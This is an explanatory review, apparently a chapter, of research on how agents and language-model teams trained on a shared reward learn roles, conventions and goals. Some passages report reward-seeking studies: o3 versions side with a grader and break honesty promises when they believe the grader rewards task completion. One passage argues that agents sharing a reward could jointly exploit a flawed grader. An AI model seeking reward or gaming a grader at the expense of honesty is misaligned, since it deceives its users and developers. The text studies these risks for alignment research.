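- **Acting to achieve the goal.** The cook may choose different actions when its usual ones stop leading to soups.

An agent carrying onions might track its partner's speed only to avoid collisions. It might even predict deliveries accurately but still choose its moves by the distance to the nearest pot.

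### Predicting teammates without looking

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which agents seemingly have to pay attention to one another. In the Prediction Game, each of four agents chooses an action at every step and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbors' previous actions. The team reward measures how accurate the predictions are.

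The researchers trained agents with IPPO, each with its own weights, some with memory and some without. They also trained "blind" versions, which received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with programmed ones that followed fixed patterns. The table gives the average scores.

| Agents | With the original team | With two teammates replaced |
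|---|---|---|
| Memory, normal observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory, normal observations | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well because agents that learn together can make themselves predictable. If each agent settles on a fixed action, its teammates only need to learn what that action is. The agents with normal observations had apparently also settled on largely fixed actions, since what they did depended little on what they saw or remembered.

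The size of the drop is informative too. Each choice has four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Of the three agents that a remaining learner has to predict, one is its old teammate and two are new. If it predicts the old teammate perfectly and guesses about the others, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The four types of agent kept between 42% and 51% of their original scores. If the score counts only the learners' predictions, this is about what we would expect from learners that still predicted each other correctly but did no better than chance with the newcomers. Agents that could see a newcomer had useful information, because the newcomers repeated each action for several steps, but they gained almost nothing from it.

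These agents may not have known how to use their observations, though, since nothing in their training had taught them to. In another experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained two agents from the start alongside two programmed partners. The partners began each episode at a random point in their cycles, so no fixed prediction would work. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycles and predict the next actions. Agents without memory did worse, and blind ones failed to predict the programmed partners. Observations and memory influenced the agents' actions much more than before.

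The same kind of network thus learned a fixed answer unless the task required it to predict its partners. This supports the selection argument, at least for IPPO with separate weights. It provides less evidence about goals, because predicting teammates is the team objective in this game, so an agent that tracks its teammates would look much the same as one that pursues the objective.

### Conventions in Hanabi

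Agents can base their actions closely on their observations and still rely on a convention, an arbitrary pattern that works only because they learned it together. In the card game Hanabi, Tessera and colleagues found that the statistical link between observations and actions reached 69% of its maximum strength, compared with 22% in SMACv2 battles. But one pair of players might learn that a hint about red cards means "play your newest card," while another pair might use blue for the same message. Players in each pair would respond to their partner's hints, but players from different pairs would misread each other.

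Cross-play between separately trained agents reveals such conventions. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced a training method called Other-Play to prevent many of them from forming. It uses a task's symmetries, meaning ways of relabeling the task that change nothing important. Hanabi's colors are an example, because the rules treat them all alike. During training, the method relabels the game at random for one of the partners:

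$$\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabeling and $J$ is the expected return. If red for one player may be blue for the other, a convention like "red means play your newest card" stops working, and the players must find a strategy that doesn't depend on the choice of color.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players choose from ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players that train together will probably settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But if two players from separate runs have each settled on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Under Other-Play, the nine levers are interchangeable, so the best strategy is to pull the tenth, and any two players trained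 this way earn 0.9.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and others proposed in 2021, doesn't require the designer to know the symmetries, as Other-Play does. It trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had followed a simple fixed policy, such as acting at random, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. Gessler and colleagues found that training from more varied starting positions in Overcooked can also close much of the gap in performance between old and new partners.

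Cross-play tests whether agents are compatible, which is different from whether they have the same goal. Two players in the lever game could each represent the payoff perfectly, pursue it and still pull different levers. Players trained with Other-Play could succeed with new partners by following the rule "pull the odd one out," without representing the payoff.

### What probes find in a cook's memory

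*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that an agent can learn facts about a teammate. The researchers used PPO to train one cook in Overcooked, controlled by a network with memory. Its partners were programs they had already trained and no longer updated. Each partner could put ingredients in pots or serve soup, and partners differed in how fast they did each job.

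The learning cook had an extra action for telling its partner which job to do. To use it well, the cook had to find out what each partner was good at. Both cooks shared the reward for soup deliveries, and the training didn't explicitly require the learning cook to model its partner. But the learning cook didn't learn from the team reward alone. During the first 5 million of its 15 million training steps, it also received small, shrinking rewards for putting onions in pots and cooking soup.

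The researchers compared this cook with one that trained with a single partner, and with another that met varied partners but couldn't direct them. They then trained linear probes to predict a partner's speeds from the cook's memory:

- At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data.
- As the episode went on, they became more accurate for all three cooks.
- They were most accurate for the cook that had trained with varied partners and could direct them.
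- They were least accurate for the cook that couldn't direct its partners, although it had met the full range of them in training.

Partner diversity alone therefore wasn't enough. A cook that could decide who did what had the most use for information about its partner's abilities, and its memory contained the most of that information.

The cook trained with a single partner never had to tell partners apart, but its memory also contained some information about partners' speeds. A fast partner changes the kitchen, and a network may record those changes without using them, so probe results need careful interpretation.

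The cooks' behavior is better evidence that they use what is in their memory. The cook trained with varied partners tended to assign each partner to its faster job, even when it had never met a partner with those speeds. In another test, the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The cook switched the new partner to the job it did better, and the rate of soup production recovered. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't change the cook's memory to see whether its decisions changed, which would have tested the link directly.

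The researchers also trained blind cooks, which could observe only their own square and what they were holding. Their partners prepared onions with varying reliability. With new partners, blind cooks with memory delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with varied partners and 5.8 if they had trained with one. Cooks without memory delivered 1.08. The researchers interpret this as partner modeling, but a cook could also do better because practice with unreliable partners had taught it habits that work with most of them.

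Only one agent learns in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when a whole team learns together. They also reveal a representation of the partner's abilities, but provide little evidence about whether the cook represents a goal.

Finding a goal with a probe is harder, because a probe can detect only something that varies. If soup deliveries always earn the reward, there are no episodes with a different goal to compare. The goal could be built into the weights without appearing as a separate signal in the network's activity. Researchers would need a task whose goal changes, such as the Overcooked kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. They could probe the other cook's network for the recipe, then alter the activity that represents it and see whether the cook fetches different ingredients.

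Ulisse Mini and colleagues did a similar study of a single agent in 2023. In a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, they identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. This is evidence that the agent used the information to choose its route.

### A proxy can look like the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal. The researchers trained it on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies in the new levels, but it had learned to go right instead of going for the coin. This happened much less often when even a small share of the training levels had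 the coin somewhere else.

In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a case closer to teamwork. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, it always had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

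In training, following an expert had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. The agent clearly responded to its partner, and a probe would probably have found the partner's location in its network, but neither fact would have shown that the agent was following the partner rather than pursuing the right order.

An agent on a team can learn many proxies for the team's goal. For example, a cook might learn to bring its partner whatever the partner is about to use. This works as long as the partner is making soup, but if the partner threw ingredients away, the cook would help waste them. The cook would have learned something broader than carrying onions, but not the team objective.

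### Can the reward itself become the goal?

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the successful action. If that computation was "put onions in pots," a cooking agent can earn high reward indefinitely without having any concept of reward.

The best reply is that training can strengthen a computation about reward in the same way. Suppose an agent has learned enough about its training to predict which action will score well. If using these predictions to choose actions leads to higher scores, training will make the agent do so more often. Turner's argument shows that agents don't have to pursue reward, but it doesn't rule out that capable ones will.

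#### Evidence from single language models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in language models. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like Turner, they note that a model can score well without seeking reward in this sense.

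A model that serves its users and a model that serves the grader behave alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, which described only what each authority wanted and not how models behave.
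3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary tasks and compared their behavior.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_{\text{grader}}}{1-r_{\text{grader}}} - \ln\frac{r_{\text{other}}}{1-r_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{grader}}$ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants that style and the other authority wants the opposite, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. If $r_{\text{grader}} - r_{\text{other}}$ is positive, the model favors the grader's preference. To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

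They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

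| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards task completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and 68 in the later one. The 87% is close to the later version's rate before it saw any of the documents. The main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to keep most of its promises.

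Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 had internal activity that represented the grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from this representation, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

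Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that could do equally well in training.

#### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

The coin experiment suggests that varied training helps agents learn the intended goal, but variety could also favor the pursuit of reward. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with behaviors that score well without aiming at reward. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures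 make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether diverse training favors reward-seeking.

A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds in that step's environment by 1.1. If ten environments are used equally often over 200 steps, a strategy that works in only one of them is increased 20 times and grows about 7-fold. A strategy that works in all of them is increased 200 times and grows about 190 million-fold, so it ends up ahead even if it started out a million times rarer. With only one environment, both strategies grow equally, and the general one stays as rare relative to the other as it was at the start.

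In this calculation, any strategy that works everywhere has the same advantage. "Deliver soup" would do as well as "do whatever scores points" in a set of kitchens where only soup scores points. Training could favor the first over the second only in situations where the two lead to different actions, and a grader that always measures the intended objective perfectly never creates one.

#### What carries over to teams

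The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can make a single language model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. The same could happen to a language model in a team. It probably couldn't happen to the small networks that play Overcooked or StarCraft. They have never read about graders and usually don't observe their reward, so they have little from which to form beliefs about it.

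The studies also trained models whose scores depended on their own outputs, whereas the score of an agent in a team depends on its teammates too. Such an agent might come to seek the team's score, approval of its own contribution, or neither. Researchers could adapt the method by giving one copy of an agent the belief that the grader scores the final result, and another the belief that it scores each agent's contribution.

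If several agents did seek the shared reward, they would have no reason to compete for it, because each would receive the same number. Their common goal would be a high score rather than the team objective. If the grader had a flaw, they could all gain by exploiting it. A shared reward can therefore align agents with one another without aligning any of them with what the developers wanted.

### An experiment to separate role from goal

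To find out whether a cook has learned a role or a goal, researchers could break the link between its usual job and the team's return. One version would work like this:

1. Train pairs in kitchens where the starting position determines the job. The cook on the left starts near the onions and carries them. The cook on the right starts near the dishes and serves.
2. Swap the cooks' positions between episodes, so that each learns both jobs. The partner always does the other job.
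3. Sometimes include a visibly broken pot, so that the cooks learn to put onions only in the working one.
4. After training, start the cook on the left and give it a programmed partner that doesn't do its part.

In the first test, the partner also carries onions and never serves. In the second, the partner puts every onion in the broken pot, and the working pot is empty. Different rules lead to different behavior:

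| What the cook has learned | Partner only carries onions | Partner fills the broken pot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry onions when starting on the left | Waits with an onion beside full pots | Fills the working pot, then waits |
| Do the job that the partner isn't doing | Serves the soup | Waits with a dish for soup that never comes |
| Get soups delivered | Serves the soup | Fills the working pot, then serves the soup |

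The second test is needed because a cook that passes the first may have learned only to complement its partner.

Two controls would help interpret a failure. The researchers could start the cook on the right side of the same kitchen, with soup ready, to check that it can serve from there. They could also pair it with a partner that moves in unfamiliar ways but still does its job. If the cook froze with that partner too, the likely cause would be the unfamiliar behavior.

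The researchers could then repeat the experiment with cooks that had trained with many kinds of unreliable partner, excluding the two kinds used in the tests. The selection argument predicts that cooks trained with fixed partners will mostly keep to their roles. It predicts only that cooks trained with varied partners will handle the failures they have practiced. If the cooks trained with varied partners also handled new failures in several kitchens, that would be good evidence that they were pursuing soup deliveries. If they succeeded only when a new failure resembled an old one, a larger collection of roles would explain their behavior just as well.

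## How are teams of language models trained on one shared reward?

A language model can already follow instructions, write code and discuss a plan before it joins a team, whereas an Overcooked agent starts training by acting at random. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly has to teach the language model to work with the others. But the reward often comes only once, when a program checks the team's final answer. By then the agents may have produced millions of tokens (words or word fragments).

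### Scoring attempts against one another

Many developers train single language models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. Instead, the model makes $K$ attempts at the same task, and the advantage of each attempt is its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

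Many versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model tries a math problem four times and gets it right once. The average score is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Every token gets its attempt's advantage. Training makes everything in the correct attempt more likely, including any false starts, and relies on many attempts to average out such mistakes. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

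To train a team this way, developers run the whole team several times on the same task and compare the runs. If the agents share weights $\theta$, the update follows

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A_i \sum_{k}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{k,t} \mid c_{k,t})\Bigr]$$

Here $y_{k,t}$ is a token written by agent $k$, and $c_{k,t}$ is the context available to that agent, such as its instructions, its earlier work and messages from teammates. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of shared credit MA-GRPO. Like IPPO and MAPPO, it does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. If a planner writes a flawed plan and a solver ignores it and gets the right answer, training reinforces both the plan and the decision to ignore it.

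### A lazy agent that writes almost nothing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a new version of the lazy-agent problem in ReMA, a method in which two copies of one model take turns on a math problem. A planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations. After training on the shared score, the planner did nearly all the work, while the reasoner often left its turn blank or only summarized or copied what the planner had written.

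The researchers measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoner's fell almost to zero as training went on. The team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

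Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's loss, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, $T$, so that long runs don't dominate. Suppose two runs begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the short run's choices more strongly, and early in training the runs with a lazy agent were shorter.

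This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues say that training also penalizes short failures less than long ones, but dividing by $T$ does the opposite, because it gives each turn of a short failure a larger negative update. If short and long runs succeed equally often, and as often as the group, these negative updates cancel the larger positive updates from short successes on average. Dividing by $T$ favors short runs only where the team is already doing better than its average.

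Their experiments still suggest that the division does harm. Their own method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It removes the division by $T$.
- It adds a bonus based on each turn's influence on the next one. To make this estimate less noisy, it averages over turns from different runs that express similar ideas.
- It lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. The reasoner earns a reward if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

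The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks, as percentages.

| Base model | One agent, trained with GRPO | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

With ReMA, training a pair on the shared score gave worse results than training one agent alone. Restoring the division by $T$ in Dr. MAMR reduced accuracy on the benchmark OlympiadBench from 52.3% to 47.9%. Without the influence bonus, it fell to 45.3%. The successful method therefore rewards agents for affecting what comes next as well as for the team's score. A misleading turn can also have a large influence, so the team's score is still necessary to discourage bad contributions.

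### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot AI avoided the credit problem in its model Kimi K2.5 by training only one agent, a coordinator that splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. Moonshot says the coordinator can create up to 100 subagents. They run on fixed earlier versions of the model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, gives unstable training and ambiguous credit as the reasons for freezing them. Credit is ambiguous because the final answer can be correct even if some subagents did poor work, or wrong even if some did good work.

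The coordinator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first of the reward's three terms rewards the coordinator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. This term could lead it to create many pointless subagents, so the second rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The third scores the result. The weights on the first two terms shrink to zero during training, leaving only the score for the result.

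Training also limits the number of steps on the longest chain of work. If the coordinator takes one step and then starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, this stage counts as 31 steps instead of 53. Splitting the 30-step job in two would save time, but adding a fourth subagent with nothing useful to do would not.

On broad searches, the system scored 79.0% on a measure of how completely and accurately it found the requested items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. But only one agent learns during training, and the subagents are in effect its tools. This training therefore can't make the subagents better teammates or teach them the team objective.

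### Estimating who helped

Another response is to train every agent but give each its own credit. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this by removing an agent and seeing what happens. In their main setup, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a math question. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's contribution is the difference:

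$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when its reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and −1 when it does the reverse. When the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets 0, whereas a shared reward would have given it 1. Subtracting the Solver's solo score doesn't bias the Thinker's gradient, just as COMA's baseline doesn't, as long as the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run. The Solver's reward combines the joint and solo results, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

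With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, one model improved from 25% to 35%, while another dropped from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also used more computation because it had to produce and check the extra answers.

COSAC, the method from Deshmukh and colleagues, gets individual credit without extra scoring. It is designed for agents that act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. After a batch of runs, it fits the team reward as a sum with one term per agent, as VDN does with its utilities:

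$$\hat{f}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_k \hat{\varphi}_k(a_k)$$

In COSAC, an agent's direct credit is the value of its chosen action minus the average value of the actions it might have chosen. The agent can also change what later agents do, so COSAC samples their likely responses and adds the predicted effect on the reward. Suppose an agent's answer is worth 0.1 more than its average choice and makes the next agent 50 percentage points more likely to choose something worth an extra 0.4. Its credit is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

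Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with four small language models answering ten science questions in turn. They measured the area under the learning curve (AUC), which here is the average team reward over all of training and mainly reflects how fast a team learns. When the reward was for agreeing on the correct answer, the AUC was 0.721 for COSAC (standard error 0.029) and 0.663 for MA-GRPO (standard error 0.022), so the difference is suggestive at best. When agents were rewarded for individual correctness instead, the AUCs were close, and MA-GRPO had a slightly higher final reward.

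In another experiment, four agents were trained as a programming pipeline on ten tasks. COSAC had an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.867 for MA-GRPO, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 comparisons. For teams this small, the main benefit of individual credit seems to be faster learning.

In a simpler problem with known rewards, MA-GRPO did slightly better than COSAC with two agents but worse with ten, where its shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.125 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.102 for COSAC. We would expect this pattern if teammates' contributions add noise to a shared reward.

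### Paying agents to collaborate

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model's team mode, in which a lead agent creates teammates that share one copy of the code and send one another messages. According to the report, DeepSeek trained this mode on a reward that combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for slow work. The penalty depends on the longest chain of work, as in Kimi's training.

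In preliminary tests with equal time limits, the best team setups beat the best single-agent setups on two programming benchmarks. After eight hours, teams had nearly solved 30.0% of the tasks in ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding whole programs, while single agents had nearly solved 20.4%. But a team does more computation in eight hours than a single agent does.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared agents working in teams of ten with an equal number of agents working separately. It used the same model for both and counted only the best result from each side. Teams did better on three of eight tasks and tied on three, but on one of the tasks where they did better, their lead shrank from 11% to 2% as the number of agents grew from 10 to 100. Separate agents did slightly better at formalizing a mathematical proof, and they led on a hacking task until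 both sides reached the maximum score.

The bonus also makes the agents' behavior harder to interpret. If they send each other more messages after training, the reason may be that messages help with the task, or just that messages earn the bonus. Kimi's training has less of this problem because its bonuses fade out.

### One advantage for a whole organization

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every agent and gave them all the same advantage. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. It plays every role in an organization with a CEO and up to eight specialists.

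The CEO reads the task, writes a plan and hires specialists, giving each a job title and role description. It can fire them or hire others later. All the agents share one set of weights, so a "Data Engineer" differs from a "Quantitative Analyst" only in its instructions, its tools and what it has seen so far. The agents work on the same files and coordinate through a message board with topic channels and private messages. Each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

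The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. They then applied reinforcement learning for 200 steps in 147 environments, which included software projects, financial simulations, scientific research and games. For each task, they compared 16 runs. The return of a run is the total reward that all its agents earn:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_{k,t}$$

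$N$ is the number of agents' records in the run, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in record $k$, and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at token $t$ of that record. Every token that any agent wrote in the run gets the same advantage, so the tokens in a tester's report of a bug that would have made the project fail get the same credit as those in a teammate's idle remark.

A team could earn a decent return by letting the CEO do everything, so the researchers also penalize unused positions. If a run allows $b$ specialists and the CEO hires only $h$, the run loses

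$$w\,(b-h)$$

where the weight $w$ depends on the environment. With eight positions and five hires, the loss is $3w$. Hiring itself is therefore weak evidence that the model has found teams useful. But the penalty doesn't depend on what the specialists do once the CEO has hired them.

A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. The limit starts at two hours and rises to just over five during training, and the team keeps the reward it has earned when time runs out. Suppose a program has ten parts, each worth one point and taking an hour to build. With five hours, one agent earns five points. Two agents that spend half an hour agreeing on a plan can finish four parts each and earn eight. If they spend three hours planning, they earn only four.

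Shared credit is noisy, especially with long runs and many kinds of task. The researchers dealt with this partly by using large batches, with 200 groups of runs per update at first and up to 900 later. They think even these batches were smaller than ideal, and they don't know whether the method would work for hundreds of agents.

### Better results, or just more thinking?

The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% afterward. This average includes the model working alone and with two, four or eight hires, so the increase reflects better individual work as well as better teamwork.

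The next table compares ways of using the trained model. In "Longer thinking", a single agent had to write as many tokens as the eight-hire organization before submitting an answer. In "Eight separate agents", the agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers. The last row averages the 14 benchmarks on which Zarov and colleagues tested all six setups. All figures are percentages.

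| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, longer thinking | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (math proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
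| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On the math proofs, the eight-hire organization scored 39.0% and one agent scored 23.8%, but longer thinking raised the single agent's score to 38.8%. On the 11 benchmarks where the organization beat one agent, longer thinking recovered about 80% of the organization's total gain. Choosing those 11 favors the organization, and over all 14 benchmarks longer thinking recovered about 90% of its average gain.

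The first two hires brought most of the improvement, and eight hires did slightly worse on average than four. Scores on both coding benchmarks in the table fell at the largest size. On JobBench, where agents can divide the work, scores rose with each increase in size.

The organization's clearest advantage is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated that, on standard hardware, the eight-hire organization would need about a third as long as the single agent with longer thinking, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. For a math proof, they estimated an average of 48 minutes for the organization and 132 minutes for the single agent.

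Training also seems to have taught the model to use this particular setup. Avalon-M1-Mini scored an average of 3.6 points higher with eight hires than alone on the 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super, which other developers trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower with eight hires than alone, and Inkling Small scored 5.2 points lower. Zarov and colleagues point out that those two models may just have been unfamiliar with the tools.

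### The organization that developed

The way the agents organized their work changed considerably during training:

| Behavior | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software builds | 1% | 11% |
| Runs in which an agent reviewed a teammate's work | 40% | 67% |
| Team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate | 10% | nearly 60% |
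| Software plans that divided the program into components | 71% | 36% |
| Software plans with one main builder, supported by testing and review | 22% | 49% |

Early on, specialists typically all reported to the CEO, and each had a piece of the program. Later, the CEO often hired a Lead Engineer to build the central part, which the rest of the team tested and extended. Specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as they read another teammate's. The lead was mainly a builder rather than a middle manager. It made twice as many tool calls to produce work as other specialists did, and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others.

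A single advantage can produce such roles because the same weights act differently in different contexts. Suppose 16 teams attempt a task, and the eight that include a review score 0.6 on average while the other eight score 0.5. The tokens in the reviews then get an average advantage of +0.05. So does everything else those eight teams wrote, but irrelevant remarks will turn up about as often in bad runs as in good ones, while useful reviews will keep appearing in the better ones. Over many tasks, training can teach the model to review when its role calls for it and to build when it is the lead. **Avalon-M1 therefore shows that a team can learn a division of labor without anyone measuring each agent's contribution.**

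Some of the increases may have occurred simply because the time limit more than doubled during training, which gave agents more opportunity to review work or offer help, or because the mix of environments changed. The longer time limit can't explain all of the growth in reviewing, since the number of tokens spent on reviews per hour of work also tripled. Several of the trends also appeared on separate benchmarks. For example, in three sets of coding tasks, the share of plans that divided a program into components fell from 62% to 17%.

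The figures on helping are harder to interpret because they count plans and offers even when no help followed. In one late run, a specialist in a football-betting task noticed that the shared folder contained no prediction model, asked the teammate responsible how it was going, and offered to help. The specialist may have been tracking what the team needed, or it may have learned that offering help is part of a specialist's role. Zarov and colleagues' tests of cooperation and oversight in new situations give more direct evidence of what the agents are pursuing.

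The researchers gave the model a CEO, a hiring system and a message board, and it had learned about lead engineers and code review from human writing, so it didn't invent the organization from nothing. Reinforcement learning made certain familiar arrangements more common.

### The missing comparison

Zarov and colleagues didn't have the budget to train a separate model to work alone on the same environments with the same amount of computation. Their one-agent results come from the model they trained mainly for teamwork, which worked alone in only 20% of its training runs, containing about 10% of the tokens. A model that spent all its training working alone might score well above 23.8% on the math proofs, and the average gain of 3.6 points from organizing could shrink or disappear.

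The same gap limits what we can conclude about the learned behavior. Reinforcement learning on long software projects might teach any model that testing matters and that a program needs one coherent core. To find out, researchers could train a model alone and then put it in Avalon-M1's organization. If it also appointed lead engineers and asked for reviews, these habits would come from learning to do the tasks well. If it hired specialists but ignored their work, that would be evidence that team training on a shared reward had taught Avalon-M1-Mini to work with others.

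Another run could keep the same organization but give each agent its own credit. Avalon-M1 shows that individual credit isn't necessary for teams of up to nine agents, but it might still make them learn faster, as COSAC did in smaller experiments, or lead them to divide the work differently.

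## Do language-model teams carry the shared objective into new situations?

If Avalon-M1-Mini's agents became more helpful during training because they acquired a general concern for the group, they should also cooperate more in situations unlike those they trained in.

Zarov and colleagues tested this with games and safety scenarios that the model hadn't trained on. They used ten versions of the model, from step 50 to step 200 of its reinforcement learning, and ran each test 30 times per version. They report no results from before reinforcement learning, so the first 50 steps may have changed the model in ways these tests can't show.

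### Five games about cooperation

In training, agents shared every reward. In these games, each agent has something of its own to lose:

- **Public goods.** Each agent decides how much of its endowment to put into a common pool. In a typical game of this kind, the pool grows and everyone gets an equal share. If four players share a pool that doubles, giving 10 tokens creates 20 but returns only 5 to the giver. In a second version, agents can punish one another.
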